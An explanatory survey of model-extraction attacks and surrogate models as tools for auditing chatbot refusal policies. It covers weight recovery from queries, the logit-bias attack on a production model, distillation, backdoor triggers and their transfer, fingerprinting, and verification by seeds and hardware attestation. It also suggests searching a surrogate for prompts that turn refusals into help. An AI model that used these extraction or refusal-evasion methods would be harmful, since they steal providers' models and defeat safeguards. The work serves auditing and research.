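The model has d weights and one constant, b, so there are d + 1 unknowns. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b, so each returned probability gives one linear equation. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that d + 1 queries are enough if none of them is redundant.

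For example, a filter with d = 2 counts the alarming words in a message and the mentions of the owner's consent, then outputs the probability that the message is harmful. The tester knows all this but not the weights.

| Alarming words (x₁) | Mentions of consent (x₂) | Reported probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.047 | −3.0 |

The first row gives b = −2, the second gives w₁ = 1.5, and the third gives w₂ = −1. The tester can now predict the answer for a message with two alarming words and one mention of consent. Its log-odds are 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so the filter should report 0.5. A third query with two alarming words and no mention of consent would have been redundant, because its answer does not depend on w₂.

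Three equations of this kind have a solution whether or not the filter is a logistic model, so the prediction of 0.5 is the first test of that assumption. If the filter returns 0.8 for that message, the tester has assumed the wrong kind of model.

Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic models on several datasets and recovered each one from d + 1 queries, which came to 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than one billionth. At Google's prices at the time, each extraction would have cost less than $0.10.

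They also extracted models they had trained in their own accounts on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, using between 650 and 4,013 queries for each. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, the equations are no longer linear, so they searched for weights that fitted the network's answers. With 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

Hiding the probabilities makes extraction harder but doesn't prevent it. A probability shows how far an input is from the boundary between two labels, while a label shows only which side it is on. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries when they used labels alone.

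### Finding the bends in a ReLU network

Many neural networks are made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that add up their weighted inputs and a constant, then output the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means that its output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off and the line bends. An attacker who can find these bends can work out the neurons that cause them.

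Consider a network with one input and two neurons that computes

f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − 3·max(0, x − 4).

The slope is 0 when x is below 1, is 2 when x is between 1 and 4, and is −1 when x is above 4. Jagielski and colleagues have an efficient way to find a bend, which works as follows between x = 2 and x = 6.

1. Query the network at 2 and just above 2. The output is 2 and the slope is 2.
2. Query it at 6 and just below 6. The output is 4 and the slope is −1.
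3. Extend both lines until they meet, which happens at x = 4, where the output should be 6.
4. Query the network at 4. The output is 6, so the range almost certainly contains only this bend. Any other output would mean that there are several, and the attacker would have to search smaller ranges.

This takes five queries. Repeatedly halving the range would also find the bend, but would need more queries for every extra digit of precision.

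The slope changes by −3 at x = 4. This change equals the weight going into the neuron multiplied by the weight coming out of it. The weights could be 1 and −3, or 3 and −1, because −3·max(0, x − 4) and −max(0, 3x − 12) are the same function, so no query can distinguish them. An attacker also can't discover the order in which the original network stores its neurons, or detect a neuron that never affects the output. Extraction can therefore recover the function at best, not the exact weights.

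If the model has several inputs, the attacker finds a bend and measures how much the slope changes there along each input. Suppose the slope changes by 6 when the first pixel of an image varies and by 2 when the second does. Ignoring signs, the neuron's weight for the first pixel is then three times its weight for the second. The weights have the same sign if varying both pixels together changes the slope by 8, and opposite signs if it changes the slope by 4.

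One sign for the whole neuron is still unknown, because the bend looks the same whichever side the neuron is active on. In a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), Jagielski and colleagues find the sign by choosing inputs that affect only that neuron. They raise and lower the neuron's input and see which change affects the output. Once they know the whole hidden layer, they solve linear equations to get the output layer's weights.

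They tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits. Copying a network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and copying one with 100,000 took about 1.2 million. The smaller copies gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images, and the largest differed on two. About one slope measurement in 10,000 was badly wrong, and each such error also made the neuron's constant wrong, which affects the output for many inputs. When they kept the recovered first layer and trained the rest to correct these errors, they could copy a network with 400,000 parameters with 99.3% fidelity.

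### Deeper networks and answers without scores

In a network with several hidden layers, the attacker recovers one layer at a time, starting with the first. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and treat the second layer as the new first one. But the bends from all the layers are mixed together, the attacker has only indirect control over what reaches the later layers, and small errors in recovering one layer grow in the next.

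In 2020, Carlini and colleagues extended the method to networks with up to three hidden layers and made it far more precise. For a network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters, the earlier attack produced a copy whose output could be off by about 28, even after excluding the worst one in a billion inputs. With two and a half times as many queries, the new attack reduced this error to about one 90-millionth. Copies from the earlier attack had still given the right label on nearly every image of a digit, which shows that a copy can have high fidelity and be far from functionally equivalent.

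Beyond the first layers, Carlini and colleagues found the missing signs by trying every combination, but a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, far too many to try. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of neurons. Starting from a bend, they nudge the input in a direction that affects one neuron much more than the others. The change passes through to the output if the nudge pushes the neuron into its active range, but the neuron blocks it if the nudge pushes the other way. Because other neurons blur the result, the researchers repeat the comparison at 200 points.

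They found all 2,048 signs of a network with eight hidden layers in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The demonstration covered only the signs. A full extraction also requires each neuron's weights up to that sign, and according to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), earlier work had recovered these only in networks with three layers or fewer. The paper identifies two reasons for this limit and offers a remedy for each.

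All these attacks use the network's numerical output. An attacker who sees only labels can't measure a slope, but can trace the boundary where one label gives way to another. The boundary of a ReLU network is also made of flat pieces, and it too bends where a neuron switches. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, were the first to turn this into an attack that in theory recovers the whole function, apart from a constant factor that no label reveals. Their query count is roughly proportional to

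d₀ × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ε),

where d₀ is the number of inputs, n the number of neurons and ε the precision. Ten neurons contribute a factor of 1,024, but a hundred contribute about 10³⁰. The attack worked on networks with up to 100,000 parameters. A network can have that many parameters and few neurons if it takes thousands of inputs, because each neuron in the first layer has a weight for every input.

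In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published a polynomial-time attack that needs only labels. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) finds that the attack does not always run in polynomial time. A single neuron that is almost always active can halt it, and finding inputs at which that neuron switches off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper proposes inferring the neuron's weights from its effect on later layers.

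Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the 2025 team used access to the internals of trained networks to test its sign recovery on them. Ito and colleagues' method instead recovers the signs from measurements the attacker has already made, without further queries. Given noise-free measurements of a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method recovered 506 of 510 signs correctly. Ito and colleagues then fully extracted smaller trained networks from labels alone.

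| Attack | What the attacker sees | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, 2019 | Numerical output | 1 hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | 1.2 million queries, 99.98% of labels match |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Numerical output | 3 hidden layers, 1,110 parameters | About 230,000 queries, error at most 1 in 11 million |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Numerical output | 8 hidden layers, 1.2 million parameters | Signs only |
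| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | Up to 100,000 parameters, few neurons | Several hours on one processor core |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons, about 14,000 parameters | Over 98% of labels match |

The last figure comes from 100,000 inputs of random noise, so it doesn't show how often the copies would agree with the originals on the pictures of digits or clothes that the networks were meant to classify.

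All five attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) shows that an attacker who sees the numerical output doesn't need this information. The attacker guesses the number of neurons in a layer and begins the extraction. If the guess is three too high, for example, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros, so the attacker can work out the true number.

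### How far this is from a language model

Llama-3-8B, a small language model by current standards, has more than half a million times as many parameters as the networks that Ito and colleagues copied. That size is an obstacle to copying it, and the attacks also rely on conditions that a commercial chatbot doesn't meet.

- The attacker has to move an input by tiny amounts to either side of a bend. A chatbot's input is text, and there is nothing between one token and the next.
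- The output has to be very precise. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic, and rules them out for its own image models, which use 16 bits. Language models often use 16 bits or fewer, and their logits fluctuate from one request to the next.
- The network has to bend sharply. Most recent language models use smooth functions in place of ReLUs, and smooth functions have no bends to find.

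In principle, a network's outputs can determine its weights even when its neurons are smooth. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1994 proof by the mathematician Charles Fefferman that, for one kind of smooth neuron, the outputs determine the weights up to trivial changes such as reordering the neurons. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the outputs, which a finite transcript can't provide.

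Researchers are relaxing the conditions one at a time. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. The methods are still fragile, however. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack privileged access to the network's internal values. On their largest network, it still recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer when these were ReLUs. It recovered between 51 and 57 when they were leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of each negative total.

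### Recovering the last layer of a language model

Part of a commercial language model has proved much easier to extract. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models using only OpenAI's ordinary developer interface.

The earlier layers compute a hidden vector h, which is a list of d numbers. The last layer multiplies h by its weight matrix W to get z = Wh, a list with one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so the logits can't all vary independently.

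Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, a and b, and its logits are a, b, a + b and 2a − b. One prompt gives the logits 3, 1, 4 and 5, and another gives 1, 2, 3 and 0. A third gives 2, 5, 7 and −1, which is −0.2 times the first list plus 2.6 times the second. Every further prompt will also give a combination of the first two lists, so the logits lie in a two-dimensional subspace of a four-dimensional space.

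For a real model, the attacker collects the list of logits for each of several thousand prompts and calculates how many of the lists are linearly independent. If that number stops growing at 2,048 as the attacker adds prompts, the hidden vector has 2,048 numbers. The attacker can also recover W from these lists, but only up to a symmetry like the one in ReLU networks. For any invertible d × d matrix G, the weights WG and the hidden vector G⁻¹h give the same logits as W and h.

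The services returned only the probabilities of a few top tokens instead of all the logits, but they let developers add a chosen amount, called a bias, to any token's logit. An attacker could use the bias to lift an unlikely token into the top few, read its probability and correct for the bias. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every token's logit, apart from a shared constant.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for less than $20. They confirmed that the models' hidden vectors have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

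Ada has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its last layer has about 51 million weights, far more than any of the ReLU networks above. But a tester learns little about refusals from these weights, because the earlier layers do the computation that determines whether the answer will begin with "I can't".

### Training on collected answers

The most practical way to copy a whole language model is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. Distillation doesn't rely on bends in the teacher's function, precise scores or knowledge of the teacher's design.

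1. Choose a large set of prompts and collect the teacher's answer to each.
2. For each answer, calculate how probable the student finds each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
3. Adjust the student's weights to make those tokens more probable, and repeat over the whole set.

Training minimises the sum of −ln q over all the tokens, where q is the probability the student assigns to each token. Suppose the teacher's answer begins "I can't", and the student assigns "I" a probability of 0.1 and "can't" a probability of 0.5. The two tokens contribute 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0 to the sum. If training raises the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.9, the tokens' contribution falls to about 0.46.

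If the teacher refuses the question about the neighbour's door 70% of the time, the student can learn that rate only from repeated answers, or from many similar prompts. Where the service returns token probabilities, they show the rate much more directly.

The choice of training method can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier that had 95.75% accuracy across ten kinds of object. Ordinary training on 250 images labelled by the original produced a copy with 54% fidelity. A method that also learned from images the original had not labelled reached 89% with the same 250 queries and 94% with 4,000.

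High fidelity is harder to reach by training a copy than by solving for the original's weights, because chance during training also affects the copy's answers. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier of clothing pictures on the same labels, varying only the random choices made during training, so any disagreement between copies came from chance rather than from the original. The copies agreed on 93.4% of test pictures and on 60% of images made of random noise. Fixing the random choices raised agreement on the test pictures only to 93.7%, because the processors also added small variations.

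They conclude that an attacker using this method could not exceed about 93.4% on that task. Their best copy of another classifier, for photographs of house numbers, reached 97.6%, so the limit is not general. Hasan's distilled students were also imperfect copies.

Even when a copy does match a network's predictions, Biswas and colleagues stress, it need not have the same parameters.

A tester who only cares about refusals can train a surrogate to predict whether the model will refuse, which is simpler than imitating whole answers. Yao and colleagues (2025) similarly used queries to approximate a guardrail's decisions.

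Companies distill their own models into smaller ones, but object when competitors distill their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through its public services. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't check the accusation because it rests on Anthropic's own records. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how closely any resulting model matches Claude, since a competitor wants a capable model and has little reason to copy Claude's mistakes.

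Collecting many thousands of answers to train a surrogate can look to a provider like an attempt to steal the model, and the provider may close the tester's account before the tester has enough data.

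## What a surrogate adds to the evidence and what it takes away

A tester who has built a surrogate can inspect its weights and run it as often as they like, without paying for queries or risking their account. But the tester wants to know about the original model. How much the surrogate shows about the original depends on how the tester built it and what they conclude from it.

### When the tester recovers the weights

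With an exact copy, a tester can predict the model's output on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, the filter whose weights the tester worked out from three reported probabilities has log-odds of 1.5x₁ − x₂ − 2, where x₁ is the number of alarming words and x₂ is the number of times the message mentions the owner's consent. If the filter blocks messages with a probability above 0.5, it blocks whenever 1.5x₁ − x₂ is greater than 2. The tester then knows that a message with one alarming word always gets through, and that a message with three gets through only if it mentions consent at least three times.

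Jagielski and colleagues mention that an exact copy's internal values may also show that the network has learned something unrelated to its task. For example, a network that sorts messages by harm might have learned to recognise the writer's nationality.

All of this assumes that the original is the kind of model the tester solved for. Suppose a programmer added one line to the filter that lets through any message containing the word "lighthouse". The tester's three queries would get the same answers as before and give the same weights. A fourth query would confirm them unless it mentioned a lighthouse. For a message about breaking into a lighthouse that contained two alarming words, the copy would put the probability of harm at 73%, and the tester would wrongly expect the filter to block it.

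Gaps in a surrogate are easier to notice when they fall inside the assumed class. An attacker who knows that a layer has 64 neurons and has recovered 61 can tell that three are missing, but has no such count for the code around the network. Commercial chatbots can combine a model with guardrails, a router and hidden instructions, so the assumption that a single network produced every answer is often false.

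### What agreement on many prompts shows

A surrogate that only imitates the original can still predict its behavior well. Suppose a tester trains one to predict whether a chatbot will refuse, then compares the two on 10,000 new prompts and finds no disagreement. By the formula for detecting exceptions, the tester can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of prompts from that source. This is enough to forecast refusals of similar prompts without knowing how either system works.

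But suppose the chatbot also has a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 prompts. The 10,000 prompts had only about a 10% chance of including it, so perfect agreement is almost as likely with the trigger as without it. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 300,000 prompts. The tester could easily run the surrogate on millions more prompts, but would also need the original's answers to those prompts to compare the two.

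High fidelity is evidence that the original follows a simple rule only if the surrogate is itself short, such as a five-line rule. A surrogate with billions of parameters can reproduce behaviour that nobody could write down.

Low fidelity is weaker evidence against a rule, because training may have failed to find a rule that exists. Jagielski and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of examples needed to copy a network with random weights grows exponentially with its depth. The theorem covers a large family of learning methods, including the usual ones for neural networks. Yet such a network may have a very short description, because a few lines of code and a random seed can generate it.

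The tester also needs to know how much the models would have agreed without any copying. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, trained a Llama-2 model on 2,472 multiple-choice answers from a Mistral model. Its agreement with Mistral on other questions rose from 49% to 68%. Most of the final agreement predated the training, presumably because both models already knew many of the right answers. Similarly, two unrelated chatbots will both refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent.

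### Looking inside a surrogate

The best use of a surrogate's internals is to find prompts worth sending to the original. The tester can search a million prompts on the surrogate, or use its weights to construct prompts that turn a refusal into help, and then send the 40 most promising to the original. Jagielski and colleagues point out that inputs designed to fool a copy are more likely to fool the original if the copy has high fidelity. If the original helps with one of the 40, the tester has found a real exception, regardless of how the prompt was found.

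Assuming that the original works like the surrogate is much riskier. In one of the systems described earlier, the guardrail WildGuard produced some of the refusals and the model produced the rest. A surrogate trained on that system's answers would learn both kinds of refusal in one network, so a tester who examined that network would find no sign of a separate guardrail.

A surrogate's internals also depend on the model it started as. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares language models by their patterns of attention, which determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. Its tests included Qwen and Llama models trained on the answers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. These models all had similarity scores of at least 0.987, apparently when compared with the models they started as. If so, training on another model's answers left their attention patterns almost unchanged. A tester who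 examines the internals of a surrogate based on Qwen may therefore be studying mostly Qwen rather than the model the surrogate imitates.

### Whether a hidden trigger reaches the surrogate

A tester might hope that a surrogate will share any hidden trigger in the original and make it easier to find. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested this with Qwen and Gemma teacher models that they had trained to refuse any request containing a trigger. The teachers refused at least 99% of these requests. The researchers then trained student models on material that did not directly teach the trigger.

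When the students learned from the text of the teachers' answers to ordinary prompts, they refused an average of 1.1% of triggered requests, compared with 0.75% before training. When they learned to match the teachers' token probabilities on the same kind of prompts, the average was 57.5% and the highest was 85.5%. A tester who sees only text would therefore probably get a surrogate that doesn't respond to the trigger.

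Even the higher figures come from favourable conditions. They are for the trigger that passed to students most easily, which the researchers built from words common in the training material. The 85.5% was for a student of the same size and base model as its teacher, but an outsider copying a secret model can't start from that model's base. Smaller students reached 56.5% and 19.0%.

The same training passed on other things. After a small Qwen student learned from the text of a teacher that had practised on science questions, its score on such questions rose from 50.0% to 57.3%. A student of a teacher without this practice scored 49.2%. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that such practice changes a teacher's answers in many places, whereas a trigger changes them only when it is present. A surrogate can therefore pick up much of the original's general behaviour and still miss the one exception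 the tester is looking for.

If the training prompts do include the trigger, the surrogate may learn a different version of it. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), Sumit, Rahman and colleagues trained teachers to refuse requests containing the letters "tq". They then trained smaller students on the teachers' answers and token probabilities for 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained "tq". The table shows how often the models refused when a request ended in "tq" or one of six other letter pairs, such as "zx".

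| Model | Refusals with "tq" | Refusals with other letters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen student | 95.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama teacher | 100% | 70.6% |
| Llama student | 96.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma teacher | 99.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemma student | 97.4% | 16.9% |

Someone who studied only the Llama student would conclude that its teacher reacts to only one pair of letters, when it reacts to most pairs. Although the Gemma student looks like a better copy, it refused only when "tq" came at the end of the request, while its teacher refused wherever "tq" appeared.

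To find out where the students had learned this, Sumit and colleagues trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using answers written by people and the fixed refusal for the 150 prompts with "tq". The Llama and Gemma students became almost as selective as those with teachers, so the examples alone were enough to create the trigger in them, but Qwen, the smallest student, needed its teacher.

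The researchers recommend that any such audit include a student model that has no teacher and try the trigger in several positions. A tester can do something similar by training a second surrogate from the same starting model on a different chatbot's answers. If both surrogates show the same odd behaviour, it probably didn't come from the chatbot being tested.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

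Some traits pass to a student through unrelated text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model told to love owls could write lists of numbers that gave a student the same preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect with Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that admired Donald Trump, a student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers.

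Nobody reading the numbers would have noticed anything wrong. In a check on one animal preference, a simple classifier could hardly tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. However, the effect varied a great deal. It was weaker when the teachers wrote chess moves and almost absent in the model Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on how the student is trained. LoRA saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model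 did so in 8.9%.

An outsider's surrogate is unlikely to inherit traits in this way, because the effect seems to require that teacher and student start from the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activations in roughly one direction, and the student learns the same shift because doing so helps it predict the teacher's numbers. In another model, the direction for owls affects numbers differently. When the researchers shifted OLMo in its own direction for a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote with the same trait.

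*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also used teachers and students with the same base model. It describes transfer between different models as closer to practical distillation but does not investigate it. For now, the lack of a strange preference in a surrogate is only weak evidence that the original lacks it too.

### Which model is answering

Surrogates also weaken tests meant to identify a model. Suppose the original passes such a test 95% of the time, a good surrogate 80% and an unrelated model 1%. The original is 95 times as likely to pass as the unrelated model, but only about 1.2 times as likely as the surrogate. From a pass, the tester can conclude that the system belongs to a group of similar models, but not which one it is.

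With more queries, a tester can tell a surrogate from its original if the surrogate is imperfect, as Hasan's distilled students were. Their remaining differences were clearest on prompts about style and format, slightly altered prompts, and technical questions, so these are good prompts to test. But each new surrogate may need its own test, and the tester may not know that the surrogate exists.

Much of the research on this problem exists because companies want to prove that someone has copied their model. Researchers look for a fingerprint, a pattern of answers that identifies a model. Wu and colleagues put odd text before a multiple-choice question, choosing the text so that the protected model switches from its usual answer to one it would hardly ever give. Models derived from it tend to make the same switch. The method is designed to recognise all of these models as one family, so a match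 does not show that a service is running the original.

Fingerprints don't always survive distillation. Wu and colleagues compared four kinds on the Llama-2 student of Mistral, scoring each by the share of unrelated models the student beats. Their own fingerprint scored 0.88 after distillation, up from 0.31 before. The other three scored 0.50, 0.25 and 0. This is thin evidence for their method because it comes from one student. The Mistral comparison included eight unrelated models, and a score of 0.88 is what a student would get by beating seven of them. The student had also learned from the same kind of multiple-choice questions that the fingerprints use.

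Unrelated models share many right answers, so *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong in an unusual way to detect related models. On 40 random questions, one related model gave the same answer as the original 32 times and an unrelated one 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

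Even that false-alarm rate can be too high for an accusation. If only 100 of 10,000 suspect models derive from the original, the test would flag about 88 of them and 99 unrelated models. The researchers call their scores statistical evidence and warn against using them as the only basis for a decision. They also assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test. They count distilled versions as relatives, so a match doesn't show whether the suspect is the original model or one distilled from it.

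A company can also plant a pattern on purpose. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that a watermark passed from a model to a student trained on 40,000 of its texts. But students of a model without the watermark also set off the detector slightly more than the intended 1% of the time, so the paper recommends testing such students as controls. *Watermark Basins* (2026) lists things that weaken detection, including rewriting the teacher's answers before training, training the student further, and asking about subjects outside the distillation material.

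These limits matter when someone claims that a policy has not changed. If a provider replaces its model with a cheaper distilled copy, the copy may still pass last month's tests. But the tester would be wrong to assume that what they knew about the original's rare exceptions still holds, because a trigger may have disappeared or may now apply to different inputs.

### Defences that also stop testers

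Providers defend against extraction by limiting queries, hiding probabilities, altering outputs and closing accounts. An auditor needs many of the same things as someone copying the model, including varied prompts. Hasan found that choosing training prompts on which teacher and student disagreed was not consistently better than using a random sample spread over all categories.

A limit on queries limits how rare an exception an auditor can rule out. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026), Helm, Ohata and Priebe study audits that sort models into classes by their answers, and derive an upper bound on the probability that such an audit does no better than chance. The bound falls exponentially as the number of queries grows. If it halved with every ten queries, it would be 25% after 20 queries and about 0.1% after 100.

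Query limits on each account may not stop someone determined to copy a model. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to its Chinese competitors averaged fewer than 700 per account. A limit low enough to obstruct that copying would also prevent a tester with one account from sending the 3,000 queries needed to find a one-in-a-thousand exception. The tester could open more accounts, but the audit would then look more like an attack.

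When token probabilities are hidden, extracting a surrogate from labels alone takes many more queries, and monitoring a model for changes takes more queries too. Testers can usually run the extra queries, but they lose the clearest way to measure a refusal rate close to zero.

Some defences single out unusual inputs. In *FBI*, a study of image classifiers, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) mention that a provider can reject queries close to the boundary between two labels. They used ordinary images instead, and often needed fewer than three to identify a classifier from a known list. A tester who watches inputs near the boundary cannot do the same, because that method works only on near-ties.

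Altered outputs can mislead even a tester who can collect unlimited answers. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, describe a way for a provider to choose tokens that leave a detectable pattern in any student model trained on them. If the provider turned this on for everyone, a test that compares whole answers could report a change even though refusals had stayed the same. If the provider turned it on only for accounts that seemed to be copying the model, testers might get different answers than ordinary users do, and the policy would then differ between tests and ordinary use.

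These conflicts are inferred from how the methods work, not from a count of blocked audits. A provider could ease them by exempting approved researchers from limits and account closures. But the provider would then know who is testing, so researchers should repeat a random sample of the queries from ordinary accounts. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the results from the exempt account don't describe what users get.

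### What a surrogate does for each kind of fixed policy

| Claim about the policy | What a surrogate adds | What it takes away or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It is unchanging | A saved record of behaviour to compare with later answers | A later match may come from a distilled copy that has replaced the original |
| It is rule-bound | A cheap place to look for short rules and exceptions, which the tester can then check on the original | The surrogate may miss rare triggers or learn different boundaries |
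| A separate component enforces it | Very little, unless the tester can copy the guardrail by itself | The surrogate combines refusals from the model and the guardrail in one network |
| It is the same inside and outside tests | Ideas for cues to vary in prompts to the original | A surrogate trained only on answers to tests can't show how the original treats users, and extraction defences may affect testers more than users |

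## What to ask for when queries cannot decide

If a tester cannot answer a question with queries or a surrogate, they have to ask the provider for more access. They should ask for the least access that would answer it, because a provider is more likely to agree to a small request.

| Unresolved question | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Is this endpoint running the open-weight model it advertises? | A way to set the random seed, and a description of how the software uses it |
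| Is a secret model still the one that auditors tested? | A signed report from the hardware |
| Which component refused? | Refusal codes or request logs |
| What would the model do without its guardrails? | An endpoint with the guardrails switched off |
| Does a hidden condition change the model's behaviour? | The model's activations, or permission to train it further |

### Rerunning an answer with the same seed

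A provider that advertises a published model may save money by running a compressed copy, and the text of the answers may not reveal it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish four models' answers from those of their compressed copies. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Gao's test could detect compressed copies of some large models, but not when the provider used the copy for only a fifth of requests.

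Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get much more out of each answer by removing most of the chance from it.

1. The tester sends a prompt along with a random seed.
2. For each possible next token i, the provider's software uses the seed to generate a random number g_i. It picks the token with the highest total z_i + T·g_i, where z_i is the logit and T is the temperature. The random numbers follow a distribution that gives each token its usual probability.
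3. The tester runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and adds the same random numbers to its logits.
4. At each position, the tester subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. The gap is zero if the trusted copy would have picked the same token.
5. The tester averages the gaps and compares the result with the average from honest runs, where rounding causes a few small gaps.

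For example, suppose the trusted copy has a logit of 1.85 for the first token of a refusal and 1.00 for the first token of an explanation, so it refuses 70% of the time at temperature 1. The seed gives the random numbers 0.20 and 1.20. Adding them to the logits gives totals of 2.05 and 2.20, so the trusted copy would explain. A compressed copy with logits of 1.95 and 0.90 has totals of 2.15 and 2.10, so it refuses. The tester records a gap of 0.15, the difference between the trusted copy's two totals.

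This compressed copy refuses 74% of the time. By counting refusals, the tester would need about 1,000 answers for an 80% chance of noticing the difference from 70%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. With shared seeds, the two models choose differently on 4% of seeds, so 40 answers have an 80% chance of including a mismatch. (This assumes that rounding never causes one.)

In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider ran the right model with the right settings. With 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, which cost a cent or two at typical prices. The standard score was poor at detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one Qwen model when the correctly configured runs came from several kinds of hardware.

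In a second version, the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's activations, and two tokens are enough to detect a 4-bit copy. But this record shows only that the right model processed the text. A provider could write the answer with another model and then run the right model on that answer to produce the record.

Both versions require the model's weights, so outsiders can't use either to check a model whose weights are secret. The first also requires the provider to accept seeds, except at temperature zero, where the software makes no random choices. Testers can run the temperature-zero check today, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could use the right model only for those requests.

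### Attesting the hardware

Hardware attestation can show that a secret model has stayed the same without revealing its weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could run a language model in one.

1. As the machine starts, the processor computes hashes of the core software. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in a file changes.
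2. That software checks the rest of the disk, including the program that runs the model.
3. The program computes a hash of the model's weights and refuses to run if it isn't the expected one.
4. The processor signs a report of what it measured. Users check the signature and connect to the program through an encrypted channel that the provider can't interfere with.

The program has to be open source so that outsiders can confirm that it checks the weights. For a published model, anyone can compute the expected hash. For a secret model, users learn only whether the hash has changed, which is enough to reveal whether a provider replaced its model after an audit.

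The protection slows the model modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, about 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was about 15%. The larger obstacles are that providers have to adopt the technology and users have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting a manufacturer, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a small Llama model. At that speed, proving an eight-token refusal would take almost six hours.

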